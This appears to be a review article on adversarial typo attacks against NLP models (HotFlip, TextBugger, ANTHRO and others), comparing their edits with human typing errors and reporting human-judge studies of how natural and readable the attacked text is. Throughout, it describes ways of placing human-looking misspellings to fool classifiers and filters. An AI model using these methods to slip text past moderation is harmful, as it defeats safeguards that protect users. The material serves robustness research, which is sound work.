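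People seldom get the first letter wrong. In Kukich's survey, first-letter errors range from 1.4% of typing errors in one collection to 15% in typed conversations. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* reports 18%, which it says may be unusually high. Three of HotFlip's ten printed edits change the first letter: "llps", "hips" for "ships" and "owered" for "lowered". The last two are unlikely slips because, although dropping a letter is an ordinary mistake, skilled typists rarely drop the first one, according to Grudin. TextBugger and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues limit first-letter changes to keep the text readable, which also makes their typos more like human ones.

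In Grudin's study, about 80% of professionals' swaps and 60% of beginners' involved letters typed by different hands. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* attributes such errors to poor timing between the hands. "Nosie" for "noise" fits this pattern because the right hand types *i* and the left types *s*, but TextBugger's "fooilsh" for "foolish" doesn't, because the right hand types both *l* and *i*. None of the attacks in the previous section chooses swaps based on which hand types each letter.

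### How likely is "mooP"?

Spelling correctors have long used a measure that can combine these patterns. Brill and Moore of Microsoft Research describe an error model as the probability *P*(*s* | *w*) that someone who intends the word *w* will type the string *s*. If the intended word is "the", this probability should be fairly high for "teh" and extremely low for "hippopotamus".

A very simple model is enough to compare "mooP" with "moos", another one-letter error in "mood". The rates below are illustrative:

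- Each keystroke goes wrong 2% of the time. Grudin's professionals had error rates of 0.4% to 1.9%, and his beginners 3.2%. In *How do people type on mobile devices* (2019), 37,370 volunteers left 2.3% uncorrected errors.
- Half of these errors replace the intended letter with another.
- A replacement for D lands on one of its neighbours in the same row or column (S, F, E or C) 60% of the time, so each has a 15% share. The other 21 letters divide the remaining 40%, or about 1.9% each.
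- The typist presses shift by accident once in 1,000 keystrokes. This rate is a guess.

Three letters of "mood" must come out right and the last must go wrong in a particular way:

$$P(\text{moos}\mid\text{mood})\approx 0.98^3\times 0.02\times 0.5\times 0.15\approx 0.0014$$

$$P(\text{mooP}\mid\text{mood})\approx 0.98^3\times 0.02\times 0.5\times 0.019\times 0.001\approx 0.00000018$$

Under this model, a typist trying to write "mood" types "moos" about once in 700 attempts and "mooP" about once in 5.6 million. "Moos" is roughly 7,900 times as likely, although both strings are one edit away from "mood".

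Most of that ratio comes from the capital. A lower-case "moop" would be only about eight times less likely than "moos". If accidental capitals were ten times as common as assumed, the ratio would fall to about 790. But the factor of eight for the distant key may be too small. In the 1928 data, keys three apart on the same hand replaced each other only about a sixteenth as often as neighbours did, and P is much further from D than that.

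The model also does not account for corrections. People fix many errors before they send a text, and a stray capital is probably easier to spot than "moos", which a spelling checker would accept as a word. HotFlip is not allowed to produce words in its vocabulary, so if "moos" is in that vocabulary, the attack can write "mooP" but not "moos", which people are far more likely to type by mistake.

### Sound, real words and spaces

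Many human errors come from how words sound rather than from slips in typing. Among the misspellings in the student essays that Kukich cites, 44% involved homophones, words that sound alike. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 errors from their German data by hand and traced 34% to pronunciation, slightly more than the 32% in which the writer left out a letter.

Phonetic errors can have the same form as a keyboard slip. Someone writing German might put "Tud" for "Tut", replacing one letter, because a final *d* in German sounds like a *t*. A keyboard model would assign that typo a low probability, since T and D are not neighbours on the keyboard. Other phonetic errors, such as "nacherly" for "naturally", change much more of the word, and an attack that allows one edit per word cannot produce them. HotFlip and TextBugger can produce a phonetic error only by coincidence, since neither uses pronunciation.

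Errors that produce another real word are also common. They made up 40% of the misspellings in the students' essays, and most were a wrong small word ("he" for "her"), a wrong ending ("arrive" for "arrived") or a wrongly divided word ("my self"). That high figure comes from handwriting and includes grammatical mistakes. One estimate in Kukich's survey is that about 16% of single typing errors produce a valid word when the dictionary is very large. Kukich adds that spelling checkers have probably raised the share of real-word errors in finished text, because they catch the others.

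HotFlip and the translation attacks don't allow changes that produce existing words, so they exclude nearly all typos that turn one word into another. Some of these typos can be serious because they leave no obvious misspelling for a reader or software to detect.

TextBugger and the attack by Gan and colleagues add spaces, whereas people more often leave them out. In 40,000 words of conversation that deaf people typed on text telephones, 13% of the nonword errors ran words together, as in "ofthe", and only 2% split a word. When people do split a word, as in "my self", they divide it where two words meet, but an attack need not split it there.

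Training translation systems on artificial typos indirectly tests how much these differences matter. If the typos closely resemble human errors, the training should prepare a system for those errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained translation systems on edits in roughly the proportions found in real misspellings, choosing the edits either at random or with gradients. They then tested the systems on text containing human errors, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

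| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 19.2 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| With random edits | 21.6 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| With gradient-chosen edits | 23.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| With human errors | 33.2 | 32.1 | 23.1 |

Gradient-chosen edits helped more than random ones, but closed less than a third of the gap between clean training and training on human errors. Matching the proportions of the four edits was not enough to close the rest. But the gap may overstate the difference between artificial and human errors, because the human errors in the training and test texts come from the same lists, as Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge of their own experiments. A system trained on them could therefore memorize particular misspellings.

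### Respellings collected from people

Attackers can use strings that people have already written instead of guessing at human habits. Le and colleagues built one such attack, ANTHRO, from 18 million sentences they had collected online. It finds respellings of a word by searching for strings that sound similar.

ANTHRO adapts SOUNDEX, an old method for indexing surnames. SOUNDEX keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds (D and T both become 3). "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats look-alike symbols as the letters they imitate, such as a zero for an *o*, and can keep more than one opening letter. Plain SOUNDEX codes both "bat" and "boat" as B300, but keeping two letters separates them into BA300 and BO300.

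The mining then takes three steps:

1. Compute the code of every distinct string in the collection and file the string under it.
2. Look up the target word's code and retrieve everything filed there.
3. Keep the strings within a chosen edit distance of the target.

In their main attack experiments, Le and colleagues kept the first two letters and allowed an edit distance of one. Given "democrats", the method can return "demokRATs".

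These rules find some errors that other attacks miss and leave out some that people make. They don't exclude dictionary words, so "too" could appear as a respelling of "to", which is a common human mistake. However, "moos" would not appear for "mood", because S and D have different digits, and errors in the first two letters can't appear. The method also matches strings by similar sound and spelling, which are only a stand-in for what their writers meant.

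Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three other attacks by checking whether each attack's respellings occur in real comments. The other attacks included VIPER, which adds accents to letters, and a version of DeepWordBug that uses look-alike characters. They took a list of offensive words and generated every respelling each attack could make. On Reddit, they tested five words and counted a respelling only if at least 50 different people had used it. For news sites, they tested more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments for the respellings.

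| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |

TextBugger's two results probably differ so much because the tests used different words and different amounts of text. The Reddit test used five of the most common swear words on a site with billions of comments, where people have tried many spellings. The news figure covers far more words and far less text, so it is a better guide to ordinary words, although even a plausible typo of a rare word may never occur in 34 million comments.

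The raw counts also make TextBugger look less artificial than its 7.1% suggests. It produced about 11,000 respellings that people had used in news comments, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000, but it produced another 141,000 that did not appear there. Selecting from this list only by how much each respelling harms the model's performance does not favor the ones people use.

A search for damaging typos may tend to avoid common human errors, because models may cope better with misspellings they have often seen. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on ten kinds of altered text. They suggest that it failed partly because some of the alterations are rare in large collections such as Wikipedia. Keyboard typos also did less damage in a test on toxic comments than in two other tasks, possibly because such comments already contain many typos. Eger and Benz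 did not separately test whether familiarity explains these results.

ANTHRO's own scores warrant some caution because its source material includes Reddit posts and comments from news sites, and strings found there are likely to turn up again in similar text. A fairer test would be to look for them in other kinds of text, such as emails or questions to a chatbot.

The comparison also can't show that ANTHRO's respellings are accidents. ANTHRO's collection for "democrats" contains both "demkcrats", a plausible slip because K is just below O on the keyboard, and the insult "democRATs". Le and colleagues list other plainly deliberate habits, such as "diiirty" for emphasis and "de-pres-sion" with hyphens. Finding a string in real comments is good evidence that people write it, but doesn't show why they do.

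### A human typo in a chosen place

An ordinary typo can occur in an unusual place, so the probability of a particular misspelled sentence depends on where the typo occurs as well as what it is. The likelihood of "moos" given "mood" accounts only for what the typo is.

In the news item about Soweto, the sentence containing "mood" has 82 characters, not counting spaces and the full stop. Suppose a typist makes one slip in it, with every character equally at risk. The chance that the slip falls on the *d* of "mood" is 1 in 82, and by the rates above, 7.5% of slips there would produce an *s*, so only about one in 1,100 of these misspelled sentences would contain "moos". If that were the only error that fooled the classifier, an attacker would choose it every time, but typists would rarely make it.

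People mistype some words more often than others, but the pattern doesn't follow a model's weak points. In Grudin's study, more than half of the beginners' swaps between hands, excluding mirror-image keys, were in small words such as "the", "that" and "for". In the text-telephone conversations that Kukich analysed, over 63% of the distinct errors were in words of two to four letters, though other collections have far fewer in short words. DeepWordBug and TextBugger instead start with the words that most affect the model's prediction.

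ANTHRO, by Le and colleagues, also takes its misspellings from people but uses TextBugger's scoring method to decide which word to replace first. Sperduti and Moreo would call the result a hybrid, because an algorithm chooses where to put a human misspelling.

Tighter rules about keys, capitals and first letters can make the edit itself more like a human error, as Gan and colleagues' list of typing errors does. The edit's location still isn't accidental, because the attack works partly by choosing damaging locations. People who misspell on purpose also choose their locations. Eger and Benz give the example of writing "Hilter" for "Hitler" to get past a filter, a swap that looks like a slip but falls on the one word the filter is meant to catch.

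## Do human judges find adversarial typos natural?

A character edit that few typists would make can still pass as a person's mistake, because readers don't check misspellings against typing statistics. Researchers have shown readers misspellings made by programs and asked whether a computer altered the sentence, which of two versions looks more human, whether a typo looks natural, or whether they noticed a typo at all. In the most direct test of typos found by search, people judged most of the misspelled sentences to be human writing, although they were more suspicious of them than of clean sentences.

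### Would a reader suspect a computer?

Morris and colleagues proposed testing whether altered texts look suspicious by mixing them with real ones and asking judges to guess which ones a computer had altered. A text passes if the share of judges who answer "altered" is at or below a chosen limit. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the guess with a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) through 3 (uncertain) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

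The researchers used four attacks on a BERT classifier of movie reviews. Three replace whole words with other words, so only the fourth, by Pruthi and colleagues, is relevant to typos. It changed "graced" to "gaced" in a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated the sentences one at a time. The results cover 603 sentences of each kind.

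| Sentences | Human (1 or 2) | Uncertain (3) | Computer-altered (4 or 5) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76% | 6% | 17% | 2.05 |
| With searched typos | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.55 |
| With replaced words (range of three attacks) | 55–71% | 7–9% | 21–35% | 2.23–2.68 |

Judges suspected 30% of the sentences with typos, but they also suspected 17% of the unaltered sentences, so the typos account for about 13 percentage points. That gap depends little on the threshold for suspicion. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures rise to 76% and 61%, a gap of about 14 points.

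The typos were still more conspicuous than some word replacements. Sentences from two of the three word attacks received scores that did not differ reliably from those of unaltered reviews, but the typo attack's scores did differ. The typos stood out even though there were few of them. The attack could misspell up to half the words in a review, but on average about 94% of the words still matched the original, or roughly one changed word in a review of average length.

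Judges often disagreed. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 63 sentences with typos and 63 unaltered sentences. All three judges gave the same score to only 7 of the sentences with typos and 13 of the unaltered ones. Three colleagues of the researchers, who did not know the study's purpose, disagreed about as much on a smaller sample, so carelessness among the crowd workers probably does not explain the disagreement.

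Much of the suspicion seems to come from the sentence rather than the typo. Tonni and colleagues trained programs to predict the scores. One trained only on unaltered reviews predicted the scores of misspelled ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.43, while one trained on misspelled reviews reached only 0.05. The test set had only 63 misspelled sentences, but the result fits an example from Morris and colleagues, in which five of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that described "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

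The form of the question matters too. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers in a study of nine word-replacement attacks, and people suspected 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. On the five-point scale, only 27% of altered sentences received a 4 or 5. Some judges who would answer "altered" given two options may choose "probably human" given five.

### What a warning does to the answer

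The crowd workers knew that an algorithm had changed some of the sentences to fool another computer system, whereas people reading reviews on a website get no such warning. In a second survey, of 750 sentences, Tonni and colleagues also told judges, correctly, that altered sentences outnumbered real ones.

The mean score of unaltered sentences rose from 2.05 to 2.42, but that of sentences with typos rose only from 2.55 to 2.70, so the gap between them shrank from 0.50 to 0.28. Tonni and colleagues stress that the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The second survey was much smaller, so the exact change is uncertain, but the warning appears to have made people doubt clean sentences at least as much as misspelled ones.

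Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why expectations should matter. Suppose a certain sort of typo is *L* times as likely in a text that a program altered as in one that a person typed. If a text contains *n* such typos and each counts as separate evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{program}\mid\text{typos})}{P(\text{person}\mid\text{typos})}=\frac{P(\text{program})}{P(\text{person})}\times L^{n}$$

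Suppose *L* were 4, an invented figure. In an experiment where a program has altered half the texts, the odds that it altered a given text start at 1 to 1, and one typo would raise them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. On a website where a program has altered one text in 1,000, the same typo would raise the chance to only 0.4%. Five such typos would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 51%.

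A reader who reasoned this way would be right to suspect a typo in the experiment but ignore the same typo on the website. Judges in a study are therefore likely to be more suspicious of a single typo than ordinary readers are. But many odd typos in one text can show even an unsuspecting reader that a program made them.

### Which of two misspellings looks more human?

Le and colleagues compared TextBugger, an attack that makes its own misspellings, with ANTHRO, an attack that uses respellings collected from online text. They ran both against BERT on 200 toxic comments and kept the comments on which both succeeded. Judges then saw the original comment with the two altered versions and chose the one that a human was more likely to have written. For example, one screen showed "He is a CHEATER" above versions containing "CHETAER" and "CHETER". In a separate task, judges chose the version that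 better preserved the original meaning. They could answer "cannot decide" in both tasks.

The judges were crowd workers and professional annotators with long experience labelling text such as hate speech. The table gives the average preference for ANTHRO, where 50% means no preference.

| Question | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is more likely to be a human's? | 71% | 70% |
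| Which version better preserves the meaning? | 82% | 75% |

Each figure rests on only 45 to 51 comparisons. The test statistics that Le and colleagues report give the 71% a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%. The preference for ANTHRO is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. Le and colleagues describe the result as a 40% improvement in stealthiness. That figure compares 70% with the 50% expected if judges had no preference, so it does not mean that ANTHRO's texts fooled 40% more readers.

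A fairly small difference can also produce a lopsided preference. In another experiment, Tonni and colleagues took 23 sentences from a word-replacement attack and used a program to find less suspicious versions. Judges who rated the sentences individually gave the original attack a mean suspicion score of 2.61 and the revised one 2.26. When judges compared the two versions side by side, the majority preferred the revised version in 18 of the 23 pairs. Similarly, TextBugger's typos could lose most comparisons with ANTHRO's and still look ordinary to someone who saw them alone.

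The reasons that judges gave are more informative than the totals. Le and colleagues grouped them and listed examples from each attack:

| Reason for the preference | ANTHRO | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a genuine typo | stuupid | sutpid |
| Is easier to understand | faiilure | faioure |
| Keeps the meaning | dummb | dub |
| Turns up more often in searches | kiills | klils |
| Is familiar from reading online | ign0rant | ignorajt |

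Several of the rejected spellings are easy typing mistakes to make. "Sutpid" swaps two letters typed by different hands, as most of the swaps in Grudin's study did. "Ignorajt" replaces N with J, a neighbouring key, whereas a zero in "ign0rant" is more often deliberate. The judges seem to have favoured misspellings that were readable and familiar. A doubled letter, for instance, does little to obscure a word.

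The annotators' answers therefore measure perceived naturalness, and for toxic comments they may have imagined someone misspelling words on purpose. Some annotators also searched Reddit to check how often people used a spelling, which favours ANTHRO because part of its collection comes from Reddit.

Le and colleagues also tested a combined attack that could use both ANTHRO's respellings and TextBugger's typos. Judges still found it more human than TextBugger alone (70% among crowd workers and 73% among professionals). Its advantage in preserving meaning was smaller (64% and 68%). Le and colleagues suggest that a few human-looking respellings are enough to make a whole sentence seem human, but a single bad typo can damage its meaning. If so, an attacker could hide an artificial-looking typo among more familiar ones.

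### Do keyboard rules make typos look natural?

ANTHRO and TextBugger differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which features of a typo convince readers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* provides a narrower test of one feature, the keyboard. It introduces MulTypo, a generator that makes typos based on each language's keyboard layout.

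MulTypo uses the four familiar edits but restricts them to imitate human typing errors. Replacements and insertions use letters from nearby keys, and swaps imitate poor timing between the hands. The keyboard layout has to match the language because the same slip produces different letters on different layouts. Someone who aims for T and hits the key to its right types a Y on an English keyboard but a Z on a German one.

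Readers marked sentences as natural or unnatural. Some sentences had errors from MulTypo, which follows keyboard rules, and others had unconstrained edits. English readers called an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural (67%), compared with 4.79 out of 15 (32%) for the unconstrained edits. That is a large difference, given that only the rules for making the errors changed. But readers still marked a third of the MulTypo sentences as unnatural.

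Arabic readers showed no such gain. Rules that make typos convincing in English may therefore not work in languages with a different script and spelling system.

Like the ANTHRO comparison, the study measures perceived naturalness, but both sets of sentences contain random typos rather than adversarial ones. The result gives some reason to expect that the attack by Gan and colleagues, which uses a list of common typing errors, produces more natural-looking typos than HotFlip. But the attack picks the most harmful typos from the list, and these may be the odder ones, so the result cannot show how natural the chosen typos look.

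### Which typos do readers notice?

Sun and colleagues asked ten people to detect typos in 100 sentences, with three seconds for each. They did not ask whether the typos looked natural. The typos came from Adv-BERT, which uses keyboard slips, sound-alike spellings and Wikipedia's lists of common misspellings, among other sources. Adv-BERT placed them in the words with the most influence on BERT, in the words with the least, or in random words. The table shows the average number of sentences, out of 100, in which a reader noticed any typo.

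| Typos allowed per sentence | Most important words | Random words | Least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 33.4 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 44.2 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

When each sentence had one typo, readers were slightly less likely to notice it if it fell on the word BERT relied on most. Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the least important words are often very common ones, such as "the" and "it". Readers know these words so well that an error in them stands out, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey". Word length probably contributes too, since changing one letter of "it" alters half the word, while "inspird" keeps six of the seven letters of "inspire".

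The difference of about four sentences in 100 is small for a test with ten readers, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much the readers' judgments varied. The gap is much wider with five typos, but that comparison is less fair. Adv-BERT stops adding typos once the model fails, which happens sooner when it targets important words. It can also run out of new words to change, because the most important words already contain typos. Sentences in the first column may therefore contain fewer misspelled words than the others, giving readers fewer chances to notice one.

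Five typos in one short sentence is also far more than most people would leave. The average sentence in this collection has about 106 characters. If a typist makes one error per 100 characters, which is within the range for Grudin's professionals, and errors are independent, only about one sentence in 200 would have five or more, so the single-typo row is the best guide to everyday text.

Readers can notice a typo without finding it unnatural. The U and I keys are next to each other, so "ut's" is an ordinary slip, and a reader who notices it may immediately recognise it as a human mistake. Someone who overlooks a typo hasn't judged whether a person made it. The Adv-BERT result helps show whether an attack would escape attention, but it doesn't measure how natural the typos seem or how likely a person would be to make them.

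The readers in Sun and colleagues' study were looking for typos but had very little time. People reading at their own pace could notice more typos because they have longer, or fewer because they are thinking about the meaning. The table is therefore more useful for comparing typo locations than for estimating how many typos ordinary readers would miss.

### The missing comparison with human errors

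In these studies, nobody judged typos found by an adversarial search alongside accidental human errors. Tonni and colleagues compared typos from such a search with clean reviews, the MulTypo study compared two sets of random typos, and Sun and colleagues compared typos in different places in a sentence. Le and colleagues came closest, but the respellings used by their attack, ANTHRO, are not all accidents, and the attack determined which ones were used and where.

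The suspicion scores are hard to interpret because the judges did not also score sentences with genuine typing errors. They gave sentences with searched typos a mean score of 2.55, half a point above clean sentences. If sentences with genuine errors also scored about 2.55, the judges would be reacting to misspellings in general. If those sentences scored 2.1, something about the searched typos would be making the judges more suspicious.

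*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports a version of the missing experiment for whole-word changes. People and algorithms both altered reviews to mislead a classifier, and a separate group rated the naturalness of the human-made examples, the machine-made examples and the unaltered reviews on a five-point scale. The human changes were deliberate attempts to fool a model, so a typo study with the same design would also need a source of accidental errors.

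Sperduti and Moreo say that researchers seldom test with real typing errors because these are hard to collect. They describe one practical method, in which people retyped questions from a question-answering dataset and could not go back to correct their mistakes. This pairs real errors with the intended text, but it keeps some errors that people would normally fix before anyone else saw them.

A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the word it appears in. If adversarial typos fell on "awful" and human errors on "the", readers might judge them differently because of the words involved. Researchers could avoid this by collecting many people's misspellings of the same word and substituting each one for the adversarial typo in the same sentence. To test the effect of location, they could then make the same types of error in words that people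 mistype more often.

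## Can people still understand text with adversarial typos?

Readers may notice a typo, or suspect that a program made it, and still fully understand the text. Some studies test this by asking readers to label the text, and others by asking them to recover the intended words. Psychologists measure how much harder text with typos is to read.

The label test is the easiest to pass. In a review of a Jodie Foster film, TextBugger altered "unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak", and the output of Amazon's classifier went from 100% negative to 89% positive. But the reviewer also wonders how Foster was "ever persuaded to make this movie", so someone who couldn't read any of the altered words would still know the review was negative.

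### Do readers give the same label?

Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 news items that their classifier had sorted correctly into four categories, and used HotFlip to alter half of them until the classifier misclassified them. At least three crowd workers labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Pruthi and colleagues compared 50 unchanged film reviews with 50 that their model misclassified after an attack. The sentiment was judged intact in 49 of the unchanged reviews and 48 of the attacked ones. They do not say who judged the reviews or how many judges there were.

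In the much larger TextBugger test, Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 crowd workers and collected 3,177 answers. The workers chose the correct label for 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Almost all their mistakes were on a few ambiguously worded texts.

Attacks that replace whole words harmed readers' understanding far more. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine such attacks with 378 people, who labelled 88.78% of original reviews correctly but only 71.86% of altered ones.

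| Attack | Correct on originals | Correct on altered texts | Drop (points) | Rough 95% range for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 87.5% | 85.7% | 1.8 | −4 to 7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 98% | 96% | 2.0 | −7 to 12 |
| TextBugger | 95.5% | 94.9% | 0.6 | −2 to 3 |
| Nine word-replacement attacks | 88.8% | 71.9% | 16.9 | 14 to 19 |

The ranges are estimates from the published figures, with each text counted once for the typo attacks and each answer counted once for the word attacks. HotFlip's median is treated as an ordinary percentage. A negative drop would mean readers did better on the altered texts.

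None of the typo studies found a statistically reliable drop in human accuracy, but only the TextBugger study is large enough to rule out a drop of more than a few points. The test by Pruthi and colleagues has very little power to detect harm. If their attack destroyed the sentiment of 10% of reviews, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer ruined reviews about one time in nine.

Li and colleagues don't give separate label scores for texts that contain only typos, so TextBugger's figure also covers synonyms and look-alike characters.

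The contrast with word replacement makes sense because a misspelled word usually keeps enough of its letters for a reader to work out the original, while a replaced word leaves no trace of it. The word attacks also varied widely in how much they harmed readers' accuracy. For four of the nine, accuracy was not reliably lower than on the original text. For two others, BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

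However, no group of readers labelled both kinds of altered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character attacks because people spot them easily and spell checkers can often reverse them.

All of these tests also use broad labels, which a typo is unlikely to change. The Soweto news item would still belong under World if "mooP" were missing. In a maths problem or an exam question, one word can decide the answer, as when the attack by Gan and colleagues changed "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound".

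The TextBugger workers also marked any words that looked suspicious or inappropriate. They found 30.1% of the changes the attack made, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to find and synonyms the hardest. The workers labelled most texts correctly while missing most of the changes, but the study can't show whether they read "fooilsh" as "foolish" or skipped over it.

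### Can readers recover the word?

A single misspelling could be a typo for several words. HotFlip changed "lowered" to "owered", which is also one letter short of "powered", "towered" and "cowered". Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the classifier's vector for "owered" was closest to those for "powered", "empowered", "owed" and "overpowered". A person who saw "owered" by itself might also guess "powered", although they present such cases as signs of a brittle model. Similarly, "loral" is one edit away from "local", "moral", "coral", "loyal" and "floral".

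The rest of the sentence usually settles the matter. Let *s* be the misspelling, *w* a word the writer might have intended and *c* the surrounding text. If the context affects which word people write but not how they mistype it, then

$$P(w\mid s,c)\;\propto\;P(s\mid w)\,P(w\mid c)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the spelling corrector's error model, the probability of typing *s* when intending *w*. The second is how well the word fits the sentence. Suppose people drop the first letter of "lowered", "powered", "towered" and "cowered" equally often. If "lowered" is 50 times as likely as the other three combined in "the central bank owered interest rates", a reader can be 98% sure that it is the intended word. Readers may therefore be far more confused in a test that shows the word alone than in one that shows the sentence.

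People can recover heavily altered sentences when the letters still look familiar. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people with native or near-native English tried to restore sentences in which a program had replaced characters with similar-looking ones. On the easiest set of replacements, they got almost no characters wrong, even when the program had replaced many.

Readers found the text easier to understand when each replacement was a variant of the same letter, such as an accented *e* for an *e*, than when it could be a different letter. Most typos that replace a letter use a different one, so these results may not carry over to typos, but a typo attack usually changes far fewer characters.

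*BERT-Defense* (2021) also compared how well a program and crowd workers restored altered sentences. The researchers made the sound-based misspellings from Eger and Benz's collection more severe because they thought the originals changed too little of each word. Such tests are good for measuring how much damage people can undo, but less useful for finding out whether one typo in a crucial word leaves a reader in doubt.

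### What if the typo is another word?

A typo that produces a real word is harder to undo. Le and colleagues' annotators thought that "dummb" kept the meaning of "dumb" better than "dub" did, and the formula shows why. People who intend "dub" nearly always type it. If people who intend "dumb" type "dub" once in 1,000 attempts, the context has to favour "dumb" by about 1,000 to 1 before the two readings are equally likely.

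"That was a really dub thing to say" probably meets this standard, because "dub" makes no sense there. "The museum is now open on Mondays" does not meet it if the writer meant "not open". Changing that one letter leaves a fluent sentence, so readers understand the opposite of what the writer meant and don't notice the error.

HotFlip bans edits that produce known words, which would normally exclude changing "not" to "now". But the ban doesn't exclude "owered", which isn't a word but could still lead a reader to the wrong word.

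Other attacks have looser protections. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes turn one word into another, although the edits more often produce a string outside the vocabulary. Their attack skips short words and stopwords, so it leaves "not" unchanged. Li and colleagues let TextBugger insert spaces only into short words because a long word might split into two real ones, as "notable" would become "not able". But short words can also split this way. For example, "away" becomes "a way".

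A dictionary check can't show whether readers will recover the intended word. A more direct test would be to show people the altered sentence, ask which word the writer meant, and reject the typo if many answer wrongly.

### How much harder is scrambled text to read?

Researchers who design typo attacks often cite work on scrambled words to argue that people can read the altered words. A popular internet text claimed that letter order hardly matters as long as the first and last letters are in place, and attributed this to research at Cambridge University that had never taken place.

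HowStuffWorks' *You Can Read Scrambled Words* suggests that the claim that people can read scrambled words grew out of a 1999 letter to *New Scientist* by Graham Rawlinson. He wrote that randomising the letters in the middle of words had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding, as long as the first and last two letters were correct. Ebrahimi et al. and Pruthi et al. both cite Rawlinson's 1976 thesis.

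Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured the effect by tracking the eye movements of 30 college students. The students read sentences in which several words had swapped letters, such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". A blog post about the study, *jumbled letters*, gives these reading speeds:

| Position of the swapped letters | Words per minute | Slowdown | Time to read 20 words |
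|---|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | – | 4.7 seconds |
| Middle | 227 | 11% | 5.3 seconds |
| End | 189 | 26% | 6.3 seconds |
| Beginning | 163 | 36% | 7.4 seconds |

The students still answered comprehension questions well, but reading took more effort. *Reading without spaces* reports that their eyes rested longer on words and returned to them more often. Pruthi and colleagues cite a page about the internet claim, written by a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. The researcher calls the 11% slowdown small and adds that people often don't notice the misspellings.

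Other eye-movement research also finds that the first letter matters most. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* describes an experiment in which "rpoblem" and "problme" disrupted readers more than "porblem" or "probelm", and changes to the start of the word were the most disruptive. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) summarise the earlier findings for adults in the same way.

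### Does this justify editing only inner letters?

Pruthi and colleagues have good reason not to change the first and last letters of words, since the eye-movement results show that changes there slow readers down most. But the results don't show that every change to the inner letters is harmless.

In Rayner and colleagues' experiment, each misspelled word kept all its letters. Pruthi and colleagues also add, remove and replace letters, which can take away information or mislead the reader. The blog post reports that replacing letters also slows reading a lot. The results are therefore better evidence that people can read "nosie" as "noise" than that they can read "noqise" as "noise".

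Rawlinson's condition may also be stricter than the attack's constraint. If "the first and last two letters" means two at each end, only one letter of a five-letter word can change, whereas Pruthi and colleagues allow edits to three letters.

How easily people can read a scrambled word depends on how many letters move as well as where they are. Eger and Benz include an attack that shuffles all of a word's inner letters and keeps the first and last in place, turning "Adversarial" into "Aadrreavsil". This is much harder to read than "Adverasrial", which swaps a single pair. Eger and Benz cite Rayner and colleagues as evidence that people can read words with shuffled inner letters, but did not test this on readers themselves.

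Attacks that make one or two edits change much less of the text than the eye-movement study did. If people can follow a sentence with several jumbled words, a single "beuatiful" should cause little trouble. A typo may be harder to understand when the context doesn't help to predict the word. Almost any opinion could complete "The film was ____", and attacks on review classifiers tend to target such opinion words.

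The inner-letter rule can also exclude typos that people would understand. "Moise" for "noise" may slow a reader down, but "the moise from the street kept me awake" is still clear. The rule is a sensible precaution for a researcher who wants text that is easy to read, but it is too strict for someone testing how much an attacker could get past a filter without losing the message. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left it out of Charmer for much the same reason.

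### Why similarity scores are weak evidence

Testing readers takes time and money, so researchers often use a program to estimate whether an altered text keeps its meaning. The program converts the original and the altered text into vectors *u* and *v*, then computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

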